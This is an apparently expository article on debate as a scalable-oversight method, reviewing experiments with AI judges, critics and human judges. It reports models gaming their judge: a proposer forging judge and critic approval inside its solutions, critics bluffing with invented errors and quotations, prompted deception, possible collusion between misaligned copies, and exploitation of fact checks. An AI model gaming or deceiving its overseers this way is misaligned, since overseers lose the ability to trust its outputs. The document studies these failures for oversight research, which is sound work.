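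They also limited each piece of writing, including the private reasoning, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think they did this because the model could already solve most of the problems, which left little room for improvement. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the model learning to fit its solutions within the limit, rather than learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

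### A lone proposer that impersonated the judge

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models, and let the debaters reason privately at length. The debater was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The researchers kept half of the problems out of training and used them for validation. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 percent of these validation problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

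The comparison condition had a proposer and a judge but no critic. This setup is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgments replace human ratings. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. It had learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's instructions mentioned an absent critic who would win if the answer was wrong. About 90 percent of the solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did at 60 percent.

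One of these solutions concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. During the day, the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The proposer wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. Since any combination of letters 1 to 7 might remain, this gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and adding these up over all combinations gives 704. The solution then invented a critic's review, which ended "Bob can't find flaws", and several approving remarks from the judge. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

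During this training, the proposer learned to write a kind of text that made the judge check less. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although its weights never changed.

Hacking of this sort also spreads easily from one problem to another, an effect that best-of-N sampling cannot reveal. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had trained on. The gap was smaller for models that learned from the judge, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others.

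### What the critic changed

Because judge accuracy can look high even for a judge that accepts everything, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.63. If the proposer learns to make every solution sound convincing, the judge might accept 68 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward would then rise from 0.75 to 0.93, while the coefficient would drop to 0.25.

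The judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. The critic also raised the proposer's peak accuracy somewhat, and accuracy then levelled off near that peak instead of declining.

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for correct answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

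To put the 2.1-point improvement in proportion, Kenton and colleagues divided it by the difference that the answer key makes:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap. This figure is uncertain because the upper end of the gap comes from a single run. The peak without a critic combines three runs, and the peak with a critic combines four. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but noted that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

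In another respect, the comparison unfairly favors the lone proposer, because the researchers used the answer key to locate each peak. A developer without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and would probably train past the best point. Kenton and colleagues consider lasting accuracy more important than a higher peak, and they are right when the answers are unknown. Debate did train more slowly, partly because only half of each training batch went to improving solutions and partly because the researchers had to make smaller updates to keep the two-player training stable.

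Some of the critic's work fit the aim of the 2018 proposal. In one problem, the proposer had to find the minimum value of an expression and answered about 15.86. It had worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this limit, an equation that needed three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge checked that single claim, found it true, and rejected the answer without having to find the real minimum, which is about 15.97.

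The critic learned to dispute correct solutions. Its standard prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm any solution that had no material flaw. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A second prompt that openly asked for the strongest evidence against the proposer led to the same behaviour. Critics picked at ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections occasionally won some votes but seldom a majority. In one case, a critic claimed that a correct solution about a geometric sequence contradicted its own logic, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the claim.

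Kenton and colleagues do not object in principle to a critic that lies, because only the proposer's first response matters in the end. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts are. The comparison holds as long as the judge can still tell good objections from bad ones.

Other ways to protect the judge did not work. The proposer learned to hack the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a steep decline. In preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, which the researchers took as a sign that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment had found that optimizing the critic added almost nothing, but under much weaker pressure. A proposer that adapts over a long training run can presumably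 learn to satisfy a critic that never changes.

It's less clear why training with debate fell short of training with the answer key. After about 40 percent of the training steps, proposers and critics no longer clearly beat slightly earlier versions of each other. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic. When they used the answer key to reward it, the critic learned reasonably well to recognise whether a solution was correct. When its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could often recognise the correct verdict without being able to persuade the judge of it, either because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge tended not to change its verdict.

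### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems without the debate. To make it rely more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written answer to fewer than 50 words. They also tested a longer format in which the proposer could respond to the critique.

The lone proposer quickly learned to exploit this weakened judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal after the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, proposer accuracy came close to its level under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the standard judge had gained nothing from the extra turn because its verdicts were already staying accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports no benefit from rebuttals among untrained debaters. Rebuttals may need both a very weak judge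 and long training to be useful.

The rebuttals helped even though they were no more honest. With the weakened judge, critics relied mostly on bluffing. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and they put their accusations in bold and capital letters. Their valid critiques mostly caught simple copying errors. Proposers replied with accusations in the same style. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal. In one debate over a correct solution, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error. The proposer explained in a few sentences why the derivative was right, and the judge agreed.

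Kenton and colleagues called the improvement a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but admitted that the critic and the rebutting proposer had not behaved as hoped.

### Players told to mislead the judge

In the experiments described so far, any dishonesty came from the reward. Kenton and colleagues also started some runs with explicit instructions to deceive. They told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in private, plant one subtle mistake, and present a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The reward stayed the same, so a successful deception would have received as much reward as a correct solution.

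At first the proposer followed the instruction clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number whose square root through eighth root, each rounded down, all differ from one another and from the number itself. The proposer's calculation found no solution, but it answered 1024 anyway, whose seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. The judge rejected the answer. In other cases the written solution mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong.

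As training went on, the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was about the same as in runs with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that ignoring the instruction was the easier way to win. Hiding an error well enough to survive scrutiny is harder for this model than finding the right answer, and the judge rewards correct answers more reliably.

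The lone proposer also learned to disregard the instruction in its prompt, so this part of the result isn't specific to debate. With the weakened judge, this took about the first fifth of training. The lone proposer then became more accurate for a while before it began to hack the judge. The proposer trained with a critic did not hack the judge.

Critics responded differently to an instruction to deceive. The researchers told them to defend wrong solutions and invent flaws in correct ones, and tested this only with the weakened judge and a proposer that had also been told to mislead. Early in training, the critics were vague and often missed obvious errors or accepted faulty mathematics. Later they frequently bluffed and claimed arithmetic mistakes that did not exist, and the judge believed them. Training never removed this habit, because a critic gains reward whenever the judge rejects a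 solution. Defending wrong solutions lost the critic votes, but the reward already encouraged inventing flaws in correct ones. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, yet the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

The researchers call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave tests of learned misaligned behaviour to future work. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change the model's learned goals or behaviour. The model still has its mathematical skill and its training to give correct answers, and it can use both just by ignoring one paragraph of text. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might do it more skilfully than the clumsy proposer here. It might also deceive only on problems where it predicted that it wouldn't be caught, so that it rarely lost reward for wrong answers.

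A model with such habits could also cooperate with its own copy. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and that two misaligned players could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start debate training while models are not yet misaligned enough to collude. The experiment with prompts therefore supports only the claim that the reward can overcome an instruction to be wrong, and provides little evidence about a model that enters training with a goal of its own.

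### Why the two experiments came out differently

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH | Competition problems, harder than MATH |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No comparable restriction |
| Length of critiques | Up to 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words |
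| Proposer accuracy with a critic | Rose during training | Rose, then stayed near its peak |
| Judge with a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Remained reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. In their view, the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving the problems and judging the solutions before training began, which would leave its critic few real errors to find. If nine out of ten solutions are correct, a critic that only points out real errors can expect to win about one debate in ten. To win many more, it would have to turn the judge against correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiment, at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at the peak, so a critic could win more often by pointing out real errors. The tight limit on reasoning may also have made real errors harder for the Qwen critic to find.

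Speaking last, which Wells and colleagues partly blamed, cannot fully explain the critic's dominance, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind format and the judge still performed well. The length of the critiques may matter more, because when Kenton and colleagues did not limit it, their critic also dominated the game.

After the critic began to hack the judge, the proposer's accuracy kept rising in the runs by Wells and colleagues but collapsed in the preliminary DeepMind runs without a word limit. The same reward can produce both outcomes. It favors correct solutions as long as a hacked judge still accepts them a little more often than wrong ones, but this advantage disappears when the critic wins nearly every debate. The runs by Wells and colleagues lasted only about 100 steps, so the same collapse might have appeared with more training. No experiment has yet varied the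 difficulty of the problems, the space for reasoning and the length of critiques one at a time, so these explanations remain guesses.

They do agree that a critic under strong optimization pressure will exploit a weak judge unless something prevents it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a similar result in a related game, where trained players settled on exploiting an estimator's weaknesses instead of behaving as theory predicts.

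### Word limits and their cost

In the preliminary DeepMind runs, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues also point to the critic's advantage in going second, because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack.

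The researchers fixed this by telling the critic to stay under a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward for every word over the limit. The same rule applied to rebuttals, but not to the proposer's solution or to private reasoning, so the critic could still reason at any length when searching for errors. Training was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models.

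The critic's 100-word limit suits problems where pointing out one false step is enough to show the answer is wrong, like the minimum that the proposer placed slightly too low. It suits errors that take longer to explain less well. The researchers worry that the limit rules out some substantive objections, which could let subtle flaws in a solution go unnoticed. The judge also has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a real gap in its reasoning may still arrive at the right number. A critic that finds a gap must therefore show that it changes the result. If that takes more steps than fit in 100 words, the critic can do little more than assert that the answer is wrong, which a bluffing critic can also do.

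## Judges weaker than the debaters they judge

Debate is meant for cases where the debaters reason better than the judge, but its clearest successes come from experiments where the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge. When the judge can see the entire problem, debaters without special training usually help it more than a lone consultant does, but the judge often does at least as well by itself.

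### What a quotation can and cannot settle

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a character in a story the judge can't see was in Paris on Monday. A verified quotation that puts her on a ship all week settles the question by giving the judge the missing fact. Even a much weaker judge can use such evidence, as long as the honest debater finds the right sentence and the judge can trust the tool that checks quotations.

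In a capability gap, the judge sees the same information as the debaters but reasons less well, so the debaters have no hidden text to quote. PrOntoQA, a test of logical reasoning, lists statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The judge can read every statement but may combine them wrongly, and a debater can't correct that mistake by repeating one of them. An opponent can point to the false step in an argument, but the judge still has to recognise that it is false.

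Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) examines 12 PrOntoQA debates that its strongest judge decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

### Nine tests, with and without hidden text

The DeepMind researchers turned nine existing tests into questions with two possible answers and used 128 questions from each. One test, GPQA, appears in two versions, so they could use the same science questions to study both gaps.

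| Kind of test | Tests | What only the debaters saw |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
| Nothing hidden | MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), PrOntoQA (logic), GPQA (very hard science), GSM8K (school mathematics solved in code) | Nothing |
| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Nothing |

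Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played both debaters. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For each turn, the model picked the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each judge also answered the questions without a debate, to test whether the debate added anything to what it already knew.

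| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of test, but the consultants were assigned the answers they argued for, a handicap Roger had objected to. The researchers agreed that this made consultancy a weak comparison. On the tests with hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

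The researchers thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that there was no capability gap to close when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The relevant judges are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which gained little or nothing when no text was hidden. GPT-3.5's improvement is weak evidence because, with this many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

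Changing the format made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and selecting the best of four drafts did not significantly help them. Asking a judge to reason in writing before its verdict tended to lower its accuracy, if it had any effect. The researchers suspected that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments. They also suspected that developers had trained these models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and suggested training judges for the task.

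### Where the truth had an advantage

The researchers measured the truth advantage as Khan and colleagues had, by giving each of five debaters one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without draft selection. Each wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged.

All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, especially on tests where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate may not be the cause, because a judge that can see the whole problem may already know the answer and favour the correct side however well the debaters argue.

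On tests where the judge could not see the text being debated, more persuasive debaters had a slightly larger truth advantage and made the judge more accurate. When nothing was hidden, the truth advantage showed no clear trend, and the debaters differed little in persuasiveness or in their effect on the judge. Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasive debaters help the judge therefore held more weakly for other hidden texts, and did not clearly extend to problems the judge could see.

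A 2024 replication found the same on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. Seven debater models wrote one argument each, and four models ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o served as judges. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently outperform the judge alone, and judges were no more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Persuasiveness had little to do with ability in this study. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive of the seven debaters, and GPT-4o as judge ranked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Some judges also favoured models from their own family, a bias that the DeepMind researchers had suspected in their Gemini judges. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues later found that persuasive debaters increased the truth advantage in mathematics, but they used a different judge and a score based on its confidence, so the two results don't directly conflict.

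### When the model chooses its side

The DeepMind study also tested the open versions of both formats, using conversations the researchers had already run. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly to see which answer it preferred. For open consultancy, they kept the conversations in which the model happened to defend that answer. For open debate, they called the debater with the preferred answer the protagonist, and the opponent defended the other. The preferred answer was correct on 88 percent of the questions with hidden text, 84 percent of those with nothing hidden and 71 percent of those with images.

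In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's choice at a similarly high rate whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject an incorrect one.

Judge accuracy can obscure this difference. Suppose a model chooses correctly on 84 percent of questions. A judge that accepts 90 percent of its choices, right or wrong, is correct on 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10, or about 77 percent of questions. A second judge that accepts 80 percent of the correct choices and 50 percent of the wrong ones after a debate is slightly less accurate, at 75 percent. But the second judge is far more useful for training, because it accepts correct answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The first accepts both equally often, so rewarding the model for that judge's approval would not train it to correct its mistakes.

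When the text was hidden from them, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. This does not settle the dispute over which comparison is fair, because Roger's proposal requires a consultant trained to predict what would convince the judge, and nobody had trained this one to do so.

### Training the judge to use a debate

George and colleagues took up the idea of training judges in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024). They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. For each question, they kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated most plausible. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three turns. The researchers trained the judges on 500 transcripts labelled with the correct answers. They also trained "blind" judges on the same questions and answers without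 the debates, so that any benefit from practising the questions would appear in both groups.

| What the judge had | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| Debate with best-of-4 arguments | 75.2% | 79.75% |

With 1,000 test questions, a gain of six points is unlikely to be noise. GPT-4o mini with a debate was about as accurate as GPT-4o as a blind judge (79.8 percent), so debate seems to have given it much of the stronger model's knowledge. When GPT-3.5 judged debates between copies of itself, its accuracy barely rose, from 69.2 to 69.75 percent. Its gain with stronger debaters therefore came from their greater ability, not just from reading two sides. This explanation fits GPT-4o mini less well, because it gained almost as much from debates between copies of itself as from debates between copies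 of GPT-4o.

The improvement depended on the training. Without it, GPT-3.5 did worse with any of the debaters than the blind judge did without a debate. Training on debates by models of mixed ability also failed to help, presumably because the judge learned to ignore arguments that were often poor.

It is less clear what the judges learned. A commenter on the post worried that the judge did best with GPT-4o's debates because it had trained on similar debates, rather than because stronger debaters are more informative. George and colleagues replied that the debaters' ratings stayed about the same with an untrained judge, and that they expected roughly the same trend if a separate judge were trained on each debater's debates. They also noted that their debaters may argue poorly for answers they know are false. The judges may therefore have learned to recognise debaters assigned to lie, as Kirchner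 and colleagues suspected of their verifier. Julian Michael described the results as "very preliminary" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Debate between recent models still does not reliably improve judges' accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, with no hidden text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates (p = 0.044), but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (p = 0.068). Both judges were right about most claims beforehand, so the debaters had more chances to mislead them than to correct them.

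Expert-level questions are even harder for a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued that hiding information from a judge is a poor substitute for using a judge less able than the debaters, because even a well-informed judge may be unable to follow a sophisticated lie. They took questions from three tests, including GPQA, and kept those on which two strong models disagreed. When each model had to defend its first answer, judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models instead worked together to find the source of their disagreement, and could change their answers, judge accuracy rose to 62.1 percent.

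For that improvement, Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models would generally follow instructions and reason honestly, whereas debate is supposed to work even when debaters are dishonest. They accepted that their method is as vulnerable as debate if a model is dishonest. When two honest models agree, the judge has less to decide, but agreement between dishonest models removes the disagreement that would have warned the judge of a problem.

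### When a critic helps

A judge might also do better with a single proposed solution and a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

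The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which counts correct and incorrect solutions as equally important. For each class, let TP be the solutions the judge rightly puts in it, FP those it wrongly puts in it, and FN those it wrongly leaves out. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the average for the two classes. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 60.8 percent. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

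The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, according to a review of transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
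| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. The size of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

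Elasky and colleagues proposed that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is from the solution alone. The judge must also treat the critique as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarize. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone is not enough.

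Both conditions held in the pairings that improved and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition matters on its own. Elasky and colleagues described their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

The results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* are also in tension with its second condition. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so an overseer could have got labels of about the same quality by accepting the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although they had told it to check both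 sides.

A later version of the post added three pairings on competition mathematics, and debate improved on consultancy in two of them. In the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate, but it was 0.750 when the judge read the solution without any arguments. Debate in this case avoided the harm done by a one-sided explanation but didn't improve on the solution alone. The larger Qwen pairing scored 0.690 with debate, higher than with consultancy (0.535) or the solution alone (0.641).

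### The objection that the critic was not an adversary

Julian Michael objected in the comments that a setup where the critic is free to agree "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and resembles a more elaborate way of grading. Michael thought oversight research should test the adversarial setting, because otherwise researchers are only trying out different ways of combining model calls. Michael also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it penalizes judges who mostly agree with the speaker, as they do in consultancy.

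Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that their debates were not adversarial, since they had let the critic choose its position to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. For future training, they outlined a game in which one player gains and the other loses when they disagree. When the players agree, both are penalized if they are wrong and receive nothing if they are right. They planned to train models on both this game and the zero-sum version.

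Their reply on the measure was stronger. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, they calculated the macro-F1 that judges would get in each format if they accepted the same share of solutions but chose them at random. It was 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a gap of about one point, compared with an actual gap of 14 points. Plain accuracy also improved, by 10.8 points for the Gemini pairing, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

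The gains are therefore real, but Michael's main objection still applies. These experiments show that a weak judge can benefit from a stronger model's honest second opinion, but not that it can resist a critic who deliberately attacks correct solutions. The judges did poorly when an honest critic was mistaken, which suggests that many would also fail against a dishonest one, and DeepMind's weakened judge in the 2026 training experiment did believe invented errors.

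### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well a judge would do as the capability gap widened. They treated debate as a game between a judge, which wins by picking the correct answer, and the model that plays both debaters, which wins when the judge is wrong. They gave each model one rating as a judge, E_G, and another as a debater, E_H. The Elo formula then gives the judge's chance of success:

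p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the judge is rated 200 points above the debaters, p is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76 percent. It falls to 50 percent when the ratings are equal, 24 percent when the judge is 200 points below the debaters, and 9 percent when the judge is 400 points below. A judge could be right half the time by flipping a coin, so anything below 50 percent would mean that the debate was misleading the judge.

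These ratings measure skill only at this game, so Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena scores to relate them to general ability. On TruthfulQA, models with higher Arena scores were better judges but had roughly the same ratings as debaters. A weaker judge therefore lowered the chance of success, while stronger debaters hardly affected it. The researchers found this promising because it suggests a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters.

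The line may be flat only because one model played both sides, so that gains in skill cancelled out. The result is therefore little evidence of how a skilled liar would do against a weaker opponent. The experiment also used only 20 questions from each of four tests. One of these was QuALITY with the story hidden, so the gap between judges and debaters was not always one of capability alone. On BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

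Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each have a 76 percent chance of success have a 58 percent chance of both succeeding. For a target model 400 Arena points above the first supervisor, debate had the highest estimated chance of success of the four oversight games they studied, at just under 52 percent. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the models they list span only 274 points, from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for GPT-4o.

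### When a few fact checks help the dishonest side

A small experiment in 2026 suggests that letting a weak judge check some of the debaters' claims can backfire. The researcher had a model invent three fictional worlds, describe each in about a page, and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times. The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could ask another model whether they supported a particular claim. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

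| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest side's win rate, 70B judge | Dishonest side's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges were wrong more often with one to five checks than with none. The 8B judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater. Once the checker had confirmed the claim, the judge accepted the rest of that side's argument. A dishonest debater could exploit this by filling its speeches with true but irrelevant statements.

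The 70B judge more often went wrong because of the checker. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have answered that the text did not address this. It answered no instead, which weakened the honest debater's case. A better checker might remove much of this effect.

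The experiment is too small to show how common the problem is. Each figure for up to five checks comes from 318 debates, but these cover only 106 questions about three worlds, and the figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates. The dishonest debaters were also weak opponents. In the sample exchange the researcher quoted, the dishonest side accepted its opponent's claim about iron output, a central piece of evidence, and called it misleading. A judge that knew nothing about the world could therefore usually identify the honest side from the transcript alone, so a few misleading checks could lower its accuracy more than helpful ones could raise it.

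## Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Judges may already have a view on the question, and if that view is wrong, the dishonest debater starts with an advantage. In two experiments on such questions, human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a lone consultant. Far fewer judges gave up a right answer after a debate than after consultancy, though debate corrected no more wrong answers.

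Suppose a judge thinks a false answer is 80 percent likely, or odds of four to one. The honest debater presents evidence that is three times as likely if the true answer is right as if the false one is. The odds fall to four to three, so the judge still gives the false answer a 57 percent chance, and the dishonest debater wins without rebutting anything. People also tend to seek out and favour information that fits their beliefs, known as confirmation bias, so they may discount the honest debater's evidence further. In 2019, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* called for research on human biases of this kind.

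Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate, but they tested it on short stories the judges had never read. The judges had no prior opinions about the stories, so these results show that debate can inform people, but not whether it can correct their mistaken beliefs.

### Ten technologies and two kinds of judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, had 507 human participants across five conditions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, along with a true and a false general belief about each development. The false belief about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has managed to build one that works reliably. In one pair about American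 policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, while the false one is that it funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.

Participants first chose between the two general beliefs, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose correctly and incorrectly. Participants then picked one of the two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In consultancy, they instead questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. No text was hidden from the judges, and the debaters did not know what the judges believed.

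| Format and judges' general belief | People | Correct before | Correct after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 1.0 |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 0.163 |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 1.0 |

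The test behind these p-values counts only people who changed their answer. After a debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. Because the researchers ran many tests, some would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and the others by progressively less. The overall improvement remains statistically significant after this correction.

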